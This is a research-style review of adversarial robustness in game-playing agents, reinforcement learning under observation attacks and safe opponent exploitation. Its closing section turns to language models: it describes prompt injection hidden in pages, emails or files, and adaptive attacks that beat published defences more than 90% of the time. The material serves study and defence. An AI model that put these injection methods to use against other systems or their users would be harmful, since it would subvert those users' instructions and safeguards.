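Guo and colleagues' method, PATROL, aims directly at a Nash equilibrium. It keeps several policies for each side, two in most of the experiments. In every iteration, each policy trains for a while against whichever opposing policy in the pool currently does best against it. At the end, all the policies play each other and the strongest on each side is kept. Guo and colleagues argue that the final pair $(\pi_1^*, \pi_2^*)$ satisfies

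$$V(\pi_1, \pi_2^*) - \epsilon \;\le\; V(\pi_1^*, \pi_2^*) \;\le\; V(\pi_1^*, \pi_2) + \epsilon$$

for all policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, where $V$ is player 1's average total reward and $\epsilon$ shrinks as the method collects more games. The right-hand part means that no adversary can push player 1 more than $\epsilon$ below what it gets against its own training partner.

That level can be low. In You Shall Not Pass, the runner-and-blocker game, one of PATROL's two agents wins only 24% of games against the other, so even a perfect guarantee for that agent would be a win rate of about 24%. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the bound differs from game to game and can't promise any particular win rate. The theorem also assumes that small changes in policy have smooth effects on the result, and that a neural network can estimate those results accurately. It covers only games in which both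 players move at once, so it gives no guarantee for Go or poker, where players take turns.

One step of the proof looks doubtful even for the games it covers. Let $\pi_i$ be player 1's current policy, $\pi_v$ its strongest opponent in the pool and $g_i$ the direction in which a small change would help player 1 most. Guo and colleagues use the inequality

$$\langle g_i,\; \pi_i - \pi_1^* \rangle \;\le\; V(\pi_i, \pi_v) - V(\pi_1^*, \pi_v)$$

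The proof derives a similar inequality for two policies that are one training step apart, then applies it to the current policy and the equilibrium policy, which may be far apart. The inequality holds if $V$ is concave in player 1's policy, which roughly means a landscape with a single peak. But the theorem is supposed to cover landscapes with many peaks. If training gets stuck on a low peak, where no small change helps, then $g_i$ is zero, and the inequality would require the stuck policy to do at least as well against $\pi_v$ as the equilibrium policy does, which need not be true. Self-play is thought to leave exploitable weaknesses by getting stuck in this way, so the proof seems to assume away the hardest part of the problem.

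The experiments are more encouraging. PATROL found the known equilibrium in all seven small test games, while the other methods often failed to converge. Guo and colleagues then ran two kinds of attack in six larger games, including You Shall Not Pass, Pong and a version of StarCraft II. The adversaries generally did worse against agents trained with PATROL than against those trained with self-play, although there was little difference in sumo with four-legged bodies. They also did worse, on average, than the victim's own training partner, as one would expect near an equilibrium. But the attacks had a fixed amount of training, and the ring adversary's slow start in Go suggests that an attack that stops early may miss a weakness.

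### Libratus's overnight repairs

In 2017, the poker program Libratus beat four leading professionals over 120,000 hands of heads-up no-limit hold'em, repairing itself during the match as they looked for its weaknesses.

Libratus's main weakness came from bet sizes. To keep the game small enough to solve, Libratus considered only certain bets in the first two rounds of betting and treated any other bet as the nearest one on its list. As a much simplified example, suppose the pot is 100 and an opponent bluffs with a bet of 75. A program that treats this as a bet of 100 folds half the time, which is the right rate for a bet of 100. The bluffer wins 100 half the time and loses 75 half the time, for an average profit of 12.5 even with the worst hand. If the program had 75 on its list, it would fold only 43% of the time and the bluff would break even.

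The professionals could look for gaps like this by trying unusual bets. Each night, Libratus picked a few of the bet sizes they had used most often that were also furthest from any on its list, then calculated how to respond to them. It used its opponents' bets only to find holes in its own play. According to Carnegie Mellon University, where Tuomas Sandholm and Noam Brown developed the program, poker programs more typically look for mistakes in their opponents' play and try to exploit them. That can leave a program open to exploitation if the opponents change strategy.

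Several things made this easier than repairing KataGo. The developers knew in advance what kind of weakness to look for, and a bet size is a single number, so adding a response to one bet also improves play against bets close to it. Libratus could also calculate a good response to each new bet, whereas a Go network has to learn the right evaluation from examples. Its opponents were four people who had a limited number of hands and faced a slightly different program each morning. The match doesn't show how Libratus would have done against an automated attacker with unlimited access to an unchanging copy.

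### Removing exploits or making them expensive

Nobody has shown that any of these methods removes every exploitable weakness from a program in a game as large as Go, and nobody can calculate the exact best response that would prove it.

Making exploits too compute-intensive to find is a more realistic aim, and the evidence on it is mixed. The original ring adversary took 2,223 GPU-days to train. The one that beat KataGo's May 2024 network took 3,671, which suggests that a year and a half of repairs had raised the compute needed by about two thirds. But 3,378 of those GPU-days had already gone into an adversary from 2023, so anyone with a copy of it needed only 293 more. Attackers can build on each other's work just as defenders can, so the next attack may take much less compute than the first.

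Czempin and Gleave argue that even a resource-intensive defence can be worthwhile if it stops attackers with few resources, especially if the developer limits how many games anyone can play. The ring adversary trained on about a million games. At 1,000 games a day, that would take nearly three years, and the adversary would have to adapt to any updates the developer made in the meantime. Tseng and colleagues suggest going further and updating the victim while an adversary is still learning to beat it. This wouldn't protect a program that anyone can download, such as KataGo, because the attacker can keep an old copy to practise on.

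## Optimal and robust policies when an attacker alters what the agent sees

Adversaries in Go can only make legal moves, but many agents act on camera images or sensor readings that an attacker may be able to alter. Even a perfect policy can then fail, because it acts on false information. Whether optimal play and robustness conflict depends mainly on whether the attacker can hide which action is best.

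### A decision process with false observations

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) defines a *state-adversarial Markov decision process* with a single agent and an attacker. When the true state is $s$, the attacker shows the agent a state $\hat s$ from an allowed set $B(s)$, such as the readings within a sensor's margin of error. The agent chooses its action based on $\hat s$, but the next state depends on that action and the true state $s$.

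For a fixed policy $\pi$, the value of a state under the strongest attack satisfies

$$\tilde V(s) = \min_{\hat s \in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat s) \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, a)\,\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \tilde V(s')\big]$$

where $p$ gives the probabilities of the next state. The minimum is the attacker's choice, and the rest is the usual average of the immediate reward and the discounted value of what follows. As with a frozen Go program, finding the strongest attack on a fixed policy is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. Finding the best policy against such attacks is harder, and there may not be one.

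### Two rooms that look alike

Suppose a robot is in one of two rooms. It should turn left in room L and right in room R. The correct turn earns a reward of 1, the wrong turn earns 0, and either turn ends the episode. The attacker can make either room look like the other.

| Policy | Unattacked (L, R) | Under the strongest attack (L, R) |
|---|---|---|
| Turn the way the room suggests | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
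| Always left | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Always right | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Toss a coin | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |

If the robot turns left with probability $p$ when it sees L and $q$ when it sees R, the attacker can reduce its chance of success to $\min(p,q)$ in room L and $1-\max(p,q)$ in room R. These chances add up to at most 1. No policy can be best under attack in every state, because it would have to do as well as "always left" in room L and "always right" in room R, and its chances would then add up to 2.

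Zhang and colleagues' counterexample has three states. With a discount factor of 0.99, the ordinary optimal policy is worth 100 from every state without an attack and 0 with one. Choosing actions by coin toss is worth 50 from every state in both cases. Always choosing the first action is worth 0 from one state and 100 from the other two. Under attack, no policy does at least as well as both the coin toss and the fixed choice from every state.

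A developer who knows how often each room comes up can still choose the policy with the best average. If the robot is in room L 70% of the time, "always left" averages 0.7 with or without an attack, and no policy does better under attack. When nobody attacks, the ordinary optimal policy averages 1, so the robust policy averages 0.3 less, and better training can't remove this difference.

Memory could help. If the robot stayed in the same room for many turns, it could turn left once, remember whether that earned a reward, and ignore the camera from then on. Zhang and colleagues consider policies that depend only on the current observation and leave policies with memory to future work.

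They also prove a limit on the damage. Let $D$ be the largest change in the policy's action probabilities that an allowed change to the observation can cause. The attack then costs at most

$$2\left[1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right] R_{\max}\, D$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward in absolute size. This is a weak guarantee. If $\gamma$ is 0.99 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the factor in front of $D$ is 19,802, while the total score cannot exceed 100. The bound therefore says nothing unless $D$ is below about half a percentage point. It does suggest a training method, which is to penalise a policy for changing its action probabilities when the observation changes slightly. SA-PPO adds this penalty to PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

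### When the ordinary optimal policy is already robust

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error*, showed that the conflict between optimal and robust policies disappears if the attacker cannot make a state look like one with a different best action.

1. The ordinary optimal policy takes the best action for the state it sees.
2. Under the condition, this is also the best action for the true state, so the policy earns its full unattacked score.
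3. No policy can earn more than that under attack, because a policy acting on altered observations is just another way of choosing actions in the same environment.

The robot example violates the condition because the attacker can make room L look like a room where turning right is best. A longer version, *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), builds the condition into the model by allowing only changes that leave the best action the same. This makes the theorem true almost by definition, so its practical value depends on how many real attacks the model excludes.

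Li and colleagues argue that the condition can fail in very few states, all of them near states where two actions tie for best or where the value of an action jumps. If the attacker can move the observation by at most $\epsilon$ and a state has $d$ dimensions, they put the volume of these states at around $\epsilon^d$. This estimate seems far too low. If the best action is "left" in one half of a cube with sides of length 1 and "right" in the other half, the states within $\epsilon$ of the dividing surface fill $2\epsilon$ of the volume, whatever the dimension. With $\epsilon = 0.01$ that is 2%, and an agent may cross the surface often.

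A better defence of the condition is that mistakes near a tie usually lose little value. Suppose moving the state by $\epsilon$ changes the value of any action by at most $L\epsilon$. An attacker who shifts the observed state by $\epsilon$ can then make the optimal policy choose an action at most $2L\epsilon$ worse than the best one, and the total loss is at most $2L\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. Where values change smoothly, the optimal policy is therefore almost robust even if the condition fails. The policy is vulnerable where a small difference in position greatly changes an action's value, such as at the edge of a cliff.

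### Changing the meaning of an image

The condition is plausible for images if the attacker can change each pixel only slightly, since this will not make a pedestrian disappear. Li and colleagues tested their agent, CAR-DQN, on four Atari games, changing each pixel by at most 1/255 of the brightness range.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, used an image generator to alter what the agent sees, for instance by removing pedestrians from a crossing. In Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, an ordinary agent scores 21 without an attack, but CAR-DQN scored −20.8 when the attacker altered every frame. In Freeway, an ordinary agent scores 34.1 without an attack, and CAR-DQN scored 10.2 with every frame altered. When the attacker altered only a quarter of the frames, CAR-DQN still fell to −20.0 in Pong and 20.8 in Freeway.

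These attacks go well beyond what CAR-DQN was trained for and break the condition, so they do not contradict the theorem. They show that limiting pixel changes is a poor substitute for limiting changes in meaning. Another defended agent in Freeway still scored about 29 when attackers changed pixels by up to 15/255, but the repainting attack cut its score to 21.8, even though the repainted images were closer to the originals. Their score on a standard similarity measure, where 1 means identical, was 0.999, compared with at most 0.75 for the pixel attacks.

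### Why ordinary training leaves agents fragile

Ordinary agents fail even when the changes are too small to alter an image's meaning. Li and colleagues give an explanation similar to the earlier argument about average scores. A *deep Q-network*, or DQN, estimates the value of each action and takes the action with the highest estimate. Training reduces the network's average error, but even when that average is tiny, almost every state can have another state close to it where the network's estimates are wrong.

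For example, let the states be the points on a line of length 1, and suppose the network chooses the wrong action in 50 evenly spaced intervals, each 0.00001 wide. It is wrong in only 0.05% of states. But every state is within about 0.01 of one of these intervals, so an attacker who can shift the observation by that much can cause a mistake anywhere. Li and colleagues prove that such cases exist for any level of average error, and that keeping the *largest* error small rules them out except where actions are nearly tied.

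CAR-DQN searches for the allowed change to each image that makes the value estimate most wrong. It gives extra weight to the situations with the largest errors.

| Game | Trained on average error: unattacked, attacked | CAR-DQN: unattacked, attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0, −21.0 | 21.0, 21.0 |
| Freeway | 33.9, 0.0 | 33.3, 33.2 |
| BankHeist | 1,326, 27 | 1,356, 1,357 |
| RoadRunner | 43,795, 0 | 49,500, 48,230 |

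Without an attack, the robust agents scored almost as well as the ordinary ones, and in RoadRunner the robust agent scored higher. Most of the protection seems to come from the search for the worst change to each image. When Li and colleagues kept the search but weighted all situations equally, the agent still scored 36,760 under attack in RoadRunner and did nearly as well as before in the other three games.

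Li and colleagues also calculated that in about 95% to 98% of frames, depending on the game, no allowed change could alter CAR-DQN's action. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) seeks to guarantee a minimum performance over a whole episode. The method adds random noise to each observation before the policy acts on it. If the attacker's change is small compared with the noise, the policy sees nearly the same range of observations as before, which limits the attack's effect.

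Agents with memory also seem harder to attack one frame at a time. *CIVA* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks on DreamerV3, which combines past images into an internal summary. On a simulated walking task, an attack that treated each frame separately reduced the agent's score by only 1.84%, even with pixel changes of up to 24/255. An attack that changed pixels in similar directions from frame to frame reduced it by 26.07%. The attackers had little time to compute each change, so these results don't show the worst case.

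### Two training goals with the same best policy

If the condition holds, training for the best score without an attack and training for the best score under attack have the same ideal solution. Li, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, found that in practice the two kinds of training produce very different policies. Both improve a policy in small steps and tend to stop where no small change helps, which may be far from the best policy.

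They trained simulated robots to move and attacked the robots' readings of their own bodies. Each cell in the table gives the score without an attack, then the lowest average score under any of six attacks. A stronger attack might push the second number lower.

| Robot | Standard training | Training against the strongest attack | SA-PPO | BARPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081, 79 | 2,101, 1,001 | 3,518, 1,286 | 3,684, 1,340 |
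| Walker2d | 4,662, 336 | 2,095, 1,270 | 4,875, 997 | 4,732, 2,699 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048, −213 | 1,412, 1,079 | 4,780, 1,443 | 4,837, 3,181 |
| Ant | 5,381, −3,107 | 1,709, 1,648 | 5,367, 2,355 | 5,024, 2,825 |

Training against the strongest attack made Ant almost immune but cut its ordinary score by more than two thirds. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often attacks happen. If every episode has either no attack or the worst of these attacks, standard training gives HalfCheetah the better average unless more than about 74% of episodes are attacked. For Ant the threshold is about 44%, because its standard policy does so badly under attack. Random sensor noise is much less harmful than a deliberate attack. Under random noise, HalfCheetah scored 4,463 after standard training and 1,363 after robust training.

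SA-PPO, the older method, keeps about 95% or more of standard training's unattacked score on every robot and does better than standard training under attack. The severe loss of ordinary performance therefore comes from training directly against the strongest attacker, and other kinds of robust training largely avoid it.

### How a strong attacker traps training

Li and colleagues explain the loss by comparing training to climbing a landscape where height is the policy's score. The strongest attacker barely lowers the scores of robust policies but greatly lowers those of fragile ones. This creates deep valleys between robust policies, which a training method that only climbs cannot cross.

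As an invented example, suppose a robot can shuffle slowly, run unsteadily or run steadily, and has to learn these in that order. Without an attacker, they score 1,400, 3,000 and 4,800, so each step is an improvement and training can reach steady running. Under the strongest attack, they score 1,100, −200 and 4,800. Steady running is still best, but training stops at shuffling because the next step, unsteady running, scores lower. Training without an attacker, however, does not favor a steady run over an equally fast one that is easy to disrupt. In a test problem with only two states and two actions, Li and colleagues found that about a third of starting policies got stuck at a poor solution when trained against the strongest attacker.

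A strong attacker can also make the task impossible. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a narrow bridge. An agent that loses all useful information in an open field can recover later, but one that loses it on the bridge will probably fall, however long it trains. A robust agent should take another route if there is one. Otherwise, the attack has to be weaker on the bridge, or the agent learns nothing.

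Schott and colleagues' remedy is to limit the attack in each situation so that the agent can still obtain a fraction $\alpha$ of the score that the strongest attack would take away. For example, if the best possible score from some point is 100 without an attack and 20 under the strongest one, then $\alpha = 0.3$ allows only attacks that leave a score of at least $20 + 0.3 \times 80 = 44$ achievable. They report that intermediate values of $\alpha$ produced policies that withstood a wide range of attack strengths and kept their ordinary performance, and that this worked better than using attacks of a fixed strength.

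### A weaker attacker inside the training loop

BARPO, the method that Li and colleagues propose, has two levels. The inner level chooses the change to the observation that alters the policy's action probabilities the most, whether or not this does the most damage. The outer level improves the policy's score under that change:

$$\max_\pi V^{\pi \circ \nu}, \qquad \nu(s) = \arg\max_{\hat s \in B(s)} \text{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid \hat s)\big)$$

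Here $V^{\pi \circ \nu}$ is the score of policy $\pi$ when it sees $\nu(s)$ instead of $s$, and KL measures how much two sets of action probabilities differ. Because this attacker is usually weaker than the strongest one, the valleys are shallower and training can cross more of them. If the condition holds, the best policy stays the same because no allowed change affects which action it takes.

This change alone raised the unattacked score by 75% to 156% compared with training against the strongest attacker. The worst score under attack rose by 4% on Hopper and by 61% to 209% on the other robots. The results in the table come from runs that also used some standard training. Mixing standard training with the strongest attacker brought HalfCheetah's unattacked score back to 4,997, but the worst score under attack was only about a third of BARPO's.

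BARPO's policies still lose between 34% and 64% of their score under the worst attack, whereas a policy at the shared optimum would lose nothing. Training may still be stopping too early, or these tasks may have no shared optimum. The earlier proofs assume a finite number of actions, but these robots choose forces on a continuous scale. The proofs also require the best action to stay the same when the readings change slightly. That condition fails almost everywhere here, because the best force usually changes slightly with the robot's position. A smooth task might still have a policy that is nearly optimal both with and without an attack, but nobody has shown that one exists for these robots at these attack strengths.

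### Image classifiers and Go

Researchers have long discussed a conflict between accuracy and robustness in image classification that better training cannot remove. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras et al., 2019) gives an example in which each input has one reliable feature that matches the correct label, say, 95% of the time, and many weak features that are each almost useless but together nearly always right. By changing each weak feature slightly, an attacker can reverse what they suggest, but the attacker cannot reverse the reliable feature. A classifier that is right 99% of the time without an attack is right at most 19% of the time under attack, while one that uses only the reliable feature is right 95% of the time either way. As with the robot in the two rooms, the best performance without an attack depends on information that the attacker can falsify.

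Go has no such conflict in principle. Both players see the true board, so a perfect policy would be the strongest possible and impossible to exploit. The adversarial training by Tseng and colleagues made KataGo weaker in ordinary games, but the original and defended networks are both far from perfect, and the defended one had spent part of its training on positions that rarely matter in those games.

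## Why unexploitable play is not the most profitable play

An equilibrium policy is safe against anyone, but it may win little from a weak opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, choosing each move a third of the time averages 0 even against someone who always throws rock.

### What an equilibrium policy wins from a weak opponent

Several actions usually tie as the best reply to an equilibrium policy. An opponent who mixes these actions in the wrong proportions loses nothing against that policy. The opponent loses only by taking an action that is worse than all of them, such as folding the best possible hand in poker. In rock-paper-scissors, the only possible mistake is to mix the actions in the wrong proportions, for example by throwing rock too often, so the equilibrium policy gains nothing from an opponent's mistakes.

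Timbers and colleagues measured the missed winnings in two small games. They trained an agent with a common reinforcement learning method for 100,000 games, which left it slightly more exploitable than a player who acts at random. They then played it against a near-equilibrium policy from 1,000 rounds of CFR+. In Leduc poker, the near-equilibrium policy won 0.72 chips per hand, about 30% of the 2.39 that a best response would have won. In Liar's Dice, a bluffing game, it won 0.655 per game, which they give as 87% of the possible amount. (Their rounded figures suggest 83%.)

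The difference probably arises because a game of Liar's Dice can only be won or lost. An average of 0.655 already means winning about five games in six, which leaves little room to do better. In Leduc poker the size of the pot varies, so a best response can also raise the stakes in the hands that the opponent plays badly.

The gap can be much wider in a larger game. *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, 2007) tested policies for heads-up limit hold'em against A60, a failed attempt at a program that exploits its opponents. A near-equilibrium policy won 93 thousandths of a big blind (mbb) per hand against A60, while a policy built to beat A60 won 2,170 mbb per hand.

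To build that second policy, they recorded how often A60 took each action in each type of situation, typically over five million hands, and computed a best response to those frequencies in a simplified version of the game. The resulting policy lost to all seven of the other programs they tried, by between 305 and 701 mbb per hand. The near-equilibrium policy, one of the seven, beat it by 620 mbb per hand without adapting to it.

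### Restricted Nash response

An obvious compromise is to toss a weighted coin before each game and play either the best response or the equilibrium policy. The winnings and the risk then shrink in the same proportion. Johanson and colleagues found a better compromise, the *restricted Nash response*. The player has a model of the opponent, $\pi_{\text{fix}}$, and supposes that the opponent follows it with probability $p$ and otherwise does whatever hurts most. The player then chooses the policy $\pi_1$ that maximises

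$$p\,u_1(\pi_1, \pi_{\text{fix}}) + (1-p)\min_{\pi_2} u_1(\pi_1, \pi_2)$$

At $p = 0$ this gives an equilibrium policy, and at $p = 1$ a best response to the model. The minimum in the second term equals the game value minus the policy's exploitability, so the score rises with winnings against the model and falls with exploitability. For any $p$ above 0, no equally or less exploitable policy can win more against the model, because it would score higher.

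Suppose we model a rock-paper-scissors opponent as throwing rock 40% of the time and paper and scissors 30% each. If the opponent must follow this model with probability $p = 0.5$, the restricted response is still to play each move a third of the time, because the opponent is free often enough to cancel out the extra rocks. With $p = 0.9$ the opponent can't cancel them out, and the restricted response is to play paper two thirds of the time and rock one third.

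| Policy | Average win against the model | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| One third each | 0 | 0 |
| Restricted response with $p = 0.9$ | 0.067 | 0.33 |
| Coin toss: always paper in two thirds of games, one third each in the rest | 0.067 | 0.67 |
| Always paper | 0.1 | 1 |

The restricted response wins as much as the coin toss but is half as exploitable. It does this by never playing scissors, the one move that loses to the model, and by sometimes playing rock to protect against an opponent who switches to scissors.

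The trade-off between profit and exploitability can be much better in poker. Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, calculated it for Leduc poker against an opponent who calls far too often. With $p = 0.5$, the restricted response won 46% as much as the best response and was only 6% as exploitable. But against an opponent who deviated only slightly from equilibrium, a low-risk response could win almost nothing.

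In limit hold'em, Johanson and colleagues chose $p$ so that each response had an exploitability of about 100 mbb per hand in their simplified game. The response to A60 won 582 mbb per hand against A60, six times as much as the near-equilibrium policy did, and lost no more than 45 to any other program. Averaged over all eight opponents, it won 78 and the near-equilibrium policy won 56, while the policy built only to beat A60 lost 142.

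All this depends on a good model. Johanson and Bowling, in *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies*, point out that restricted responses can do poorly when the model rests on few observations. They therefore set $p$ separately for each decision, so that the player relies on the model more where there is more data.

### Risking only what the opponent has given away

A restricted response can still lose money if the model is wrong. McCracken and Bowling (2004), in *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games*, had already proposed putting a cap on this loss. Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation*, went further and showed that over a series of games a player can sometimes exploit an opponent and still guarantee the game value on average. Their method relies on *gifts*, which are actions that lose even against equilibrium play:

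1. The player starts with a budget of zero and plays an equilibrium policy.
2. After each game, the player works out how the policy does on average against the action the opponent actually took. Any amount above the game value goes into the budget, and any shortfall comes out of it.
3. In the next game, the player uses whichever policy does best against the model, among those whose exploitability is within the budget.

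If the opponent was only pretending to be weak, they can win back what they gave away but no more. The budget has to be based on average winnings because actual winnings include luck. For example, someone who plays rock, paper and scissors a third of the time each may win a game by throwing paper against rock, but their policy averages 0 against rock, so the opponent has given nothing away.

Safe exploitation therefore gains nothing in rock-paper-scissors, even against a player who always throws rock. If the game had a fourth move that lost to the other three, the budget would grow by 1 each time the opponent played it, enough to allow one game of playing paper with certainty.

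The flawed Leduc agent lost far more to near-equilibrium play, at 0.72 chips per hand. Even the most exploitable Leduc policy loses only about 6 chips per hand, so roughly nine hands of equilibrium play would cover the possible loss from one hand of any response the player liked. If the model was right, that hand would add about 2.4 chips to the budget. In practice the budget would grow more slowly, because a player who never sees the opponent's folded cards has to assume the fold was reasonable.

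A player willing to risk a small loss can exploit opponents much more. *Best of Both Worlds* (2025) studies learners that fall behind a safe policy by at most a fixed total, however long the series lasts, while still learning to do almost as well as the best single policy in hindsight. In rock-paper-scissors, such a learner could risk a few games to test whether the opponent throws too many rocks, and keep profiting if so.

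Gifts are hard to identify in large games because the player must first know an equilibrium policy. Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, note that the methods for finding one don't scale to no-limit hold'em, and they extend safe exploitation to approximate equilibria. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) proposes the looser standard that a player who tries to exploit opponents should be no more exploitable than one who doesn't.

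Li and Huang instead set a fixed limit on exploitability, 0.15 chips per hand in Leduc poker, and calculate the exact exploitability of every policy before playing it. Over 800 hands against each of 24 flawed opponents, their method won an average of 0.209 chips per hand. A player who knew each opponent's policy perfectly would have won 1.169. The coin-toss method, using the same kind of model, won slightly more, 0.227, but at one point played a policy with an exploitability of 2.04.

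They also tested an opponent that played badly at first and then switched to a best response. This trap cost their method 0.009 chips per hand, compared with 1.25 for the same system without a limit.

Much of the shortfall seems to come from lack of evidence. Li and Huang estimate that it takes around a thousand observations to confirm that an opponent takes some action 28% of the time instead of 10%. A match of 800 hands supplies only tens of observations for each type of situation. If an opponent's mistakes are small and spread out, the match can end before they are confirmed, so the opponent keeps most of what a best response would win.

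### Choosing among losing moves

In a theoretically lost position in chess or Go, every move loses to a perfect opponent, so a player can try to exploit the opponent's weaknesses without worsening the worst-case result. But because every move has the same minimax value, a player who chooses moves by that value has no reason to prefer the defence that is hardest for a human to beat.

Suppose one move loses to an obvious capture and another loses only if the opponent finds ten difficult replies in a row. Both have a value of −1, so a perfect minimax player might choose either. An opponent who finds each reply 90% of the time will find all ten 35% of the time, so the second move avoids the loss about two times in three.

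Real engines estimate values rather than calculate them exactly, but an engine trained by self-play estimates its chances against an opponent like itself, which would probably find the ten replies. More search can make the choice worse. A commenter in *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, a LessWrong discussion of a chess engine that gives its opponents a head start, said the engine used to play worse when it searched more than about 1,000 positions, because it found the refutations of its own best practical tries. The commenter was not certain of the details.

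### Engines trained for odds games

That engine is a version of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program similar in design to AlphaZero. In *odds* games, the stronger player starts without one or more pieces. Leela's developers first used ordinary networks with a setting called Contempt, which makes the engine assume its opponent is weaker. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) reports that the quality of play dropped quickly as more pieces were removed. Play was especially poor without bishops, since the network seemed to evaluate positions as if the bishops were still on the board.

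The developers then trained a network on games in which White, the side giving odds, was the stronger player. Its evaluations already reflect how difficult a position is for the weaker side, so it needs less search to find a good practical move. According to the LessWrong discussion, the training opponents were Maia networks, which imitate human play.

In March 2026, Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* reported on a contest in which the engine gave up its queen for one of its opponent's knights. Grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who runs the bots, offered $300 to the first strong titled player to come out ahead over 30 consecutive blitz games. With three minutes per player, the bot scored over 86% in the first 300 games, against international masters and a grandmaster. Kaufman then allowed an extra second per move. Several grandmasters still failed before Jeffery Xiong, one of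 the world's strongest blitz players, won the prize 20–14.

Kaufman writes that the bot often aimed for closed positions, where its opponent could hardly make progress without giving back material, and that it took more than 70 moves on average to beat. The short time limit helped the bot a great deal, and Kaufman expects its results to get noticeably worse with every minute added. The bot had no network made for these odds and used one made for games without a rook, so a dedicated network might do better.

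### Shin Jin-seo's match with KataGo

KataGo faced the same kind of problem in July 2026, when it gave Shin Jin-seo a two-stone handicap. Its evaluators estimated before the first move that Shin had a 99% chance of winning and a lead of about 18.5 points. Shin had five hours per game plus 30-second periods, according to Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), while KataGo could not search during Shin's turns.

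Shin lost the first game. Son reports in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo* that KataGo's second move was an unusual approach to one of Shin's corner stones. Shin thought the move might have lost KataGo about a point, but said it made a month of preparation useless. A move that is slightly bad in theory can therefore be good against a particular person, although nothing suggests that KataGo chose this one for that reason.

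In the second game, Shin chose a known opening sequence of more than 50 moves, which settled a quarter of the board and left KataGo less room for complications. Yangcheng Evening News identifies the sequence as Mi Yuting's Flying Dagger, which many Go programs once misplayed, while International Business Times Australia's *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win* calls it the AlphaGo joseki. Neither reports a mistake by KataGo in it. Korea JoongAng Daily reports that Shin later cut a large white group in two after checking that there was enough time left to calculate the fight. Shin won by 4.5 points.

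Shin won the third game by 11.5 points, and his estimated chance of winning never fell below 95%. Afterwards he told The Korea Times that KataGo's weakness seemed to be that it was too perfect: "Even when it is behind, it doesn't take desperate risks."

The remark fits how such programs choose moves. Losing by 4.5 points is no better than losing by 50, so a player who is behind should accept a worse expected score for a better chance of confusing the opponent. KataGo's search gives some weight to the score as well as to winning, which favours catching up gradually. Its default settings for handicap games assume a weaker opponent, but this is much cruder than training against imitations of human players. Leela's results suggest that such training could make KataGo harder to beat at a two-stone handicap, though Go may offer fewer chances to confuse a professional who has five hours to think.

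In both of Shin's wins, KataGo lost because it had started too far behind. Unlike in the ring attack, it played better than its opponent over the whole game, gaining about 14 points from the starting position in the second game and 7 in the third.

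## Language models facing attackers who adapt

Tseng and colleagues chose Go partly because a Go agent should be easy to make robust. KataGo is superhuman, an opponent has only a few hundred legal moves to choose from, and strong play does not conflict in principle with robust play. Their defences still failed, so they expect robustness to be even harder to achieve in open-ended applications, such as chatbots built on language models.

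The inference is a good reason not to assume that a very capable language model will be robust. It is a weaker reason to predict that every defence will fail. A Go program has to move even in positions it misjudges, and one bad move can lose the game, whereas a language model can refuse a suspicious request, and its developer can add other safeguards.

### From moves to text

In a *jailbreak*, a user tries to get help that the developer's rules forbid. In a *prompt injection*, someone tries to override the instructions of the model's user or developer, often by hiding text in a web page, email or file that the model will read. Injections matter most for models acting as agents that can send messages, edit files or spend money.

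A language model's policy gives the probability of each next *token* (a word or part of a word) given the text so far, and the adversary writes some of that text. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{175}$ possible 35-token passages, more than the number of states in Go. Training can cover only a tiny fraction of these passages.

Conversation also has no known game value, so nobody can say how far a model falls below the best possible guarantee. Researchers instead report the *attack success rate*, the share of attempts in which the model does what the attacker wanted. A low rate may mean only that the attacker was weak, or that the model refuses everything, including harmless requests. Researchers therefore also need to report how well the model still does its job.

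A company that runs its own model has an advantage against attackers over the developers of a program that anyone can download, because it can retrain the model and limit how often anyone queries it.

### Fixed tests and adaptive attackers

Developers often test defences on a fixed list of known attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who could adapt. Each attacker, whether a program or a person, tried a prompt, saw how well it worked, then revised it and tried again. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences, although the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them.

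These attackers had large computing budgets because the aim was to find out whether anyone could break each defence, not how much computing that would take. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave its attacker much less computing. The attacker is a language model that writes a prompt injection and has six rounds to improve it. Its only feedback is how often the injection succeeded, and it isn't told which defence it faces.

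| Defence | Approach | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adaptive attacks | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | marks which text to trust | as low as 1% | over 95% | Nasr and colleagues |
| MetaSecAlign | trains the model on attacks | 2% | 96% | Nasr and colleagues |
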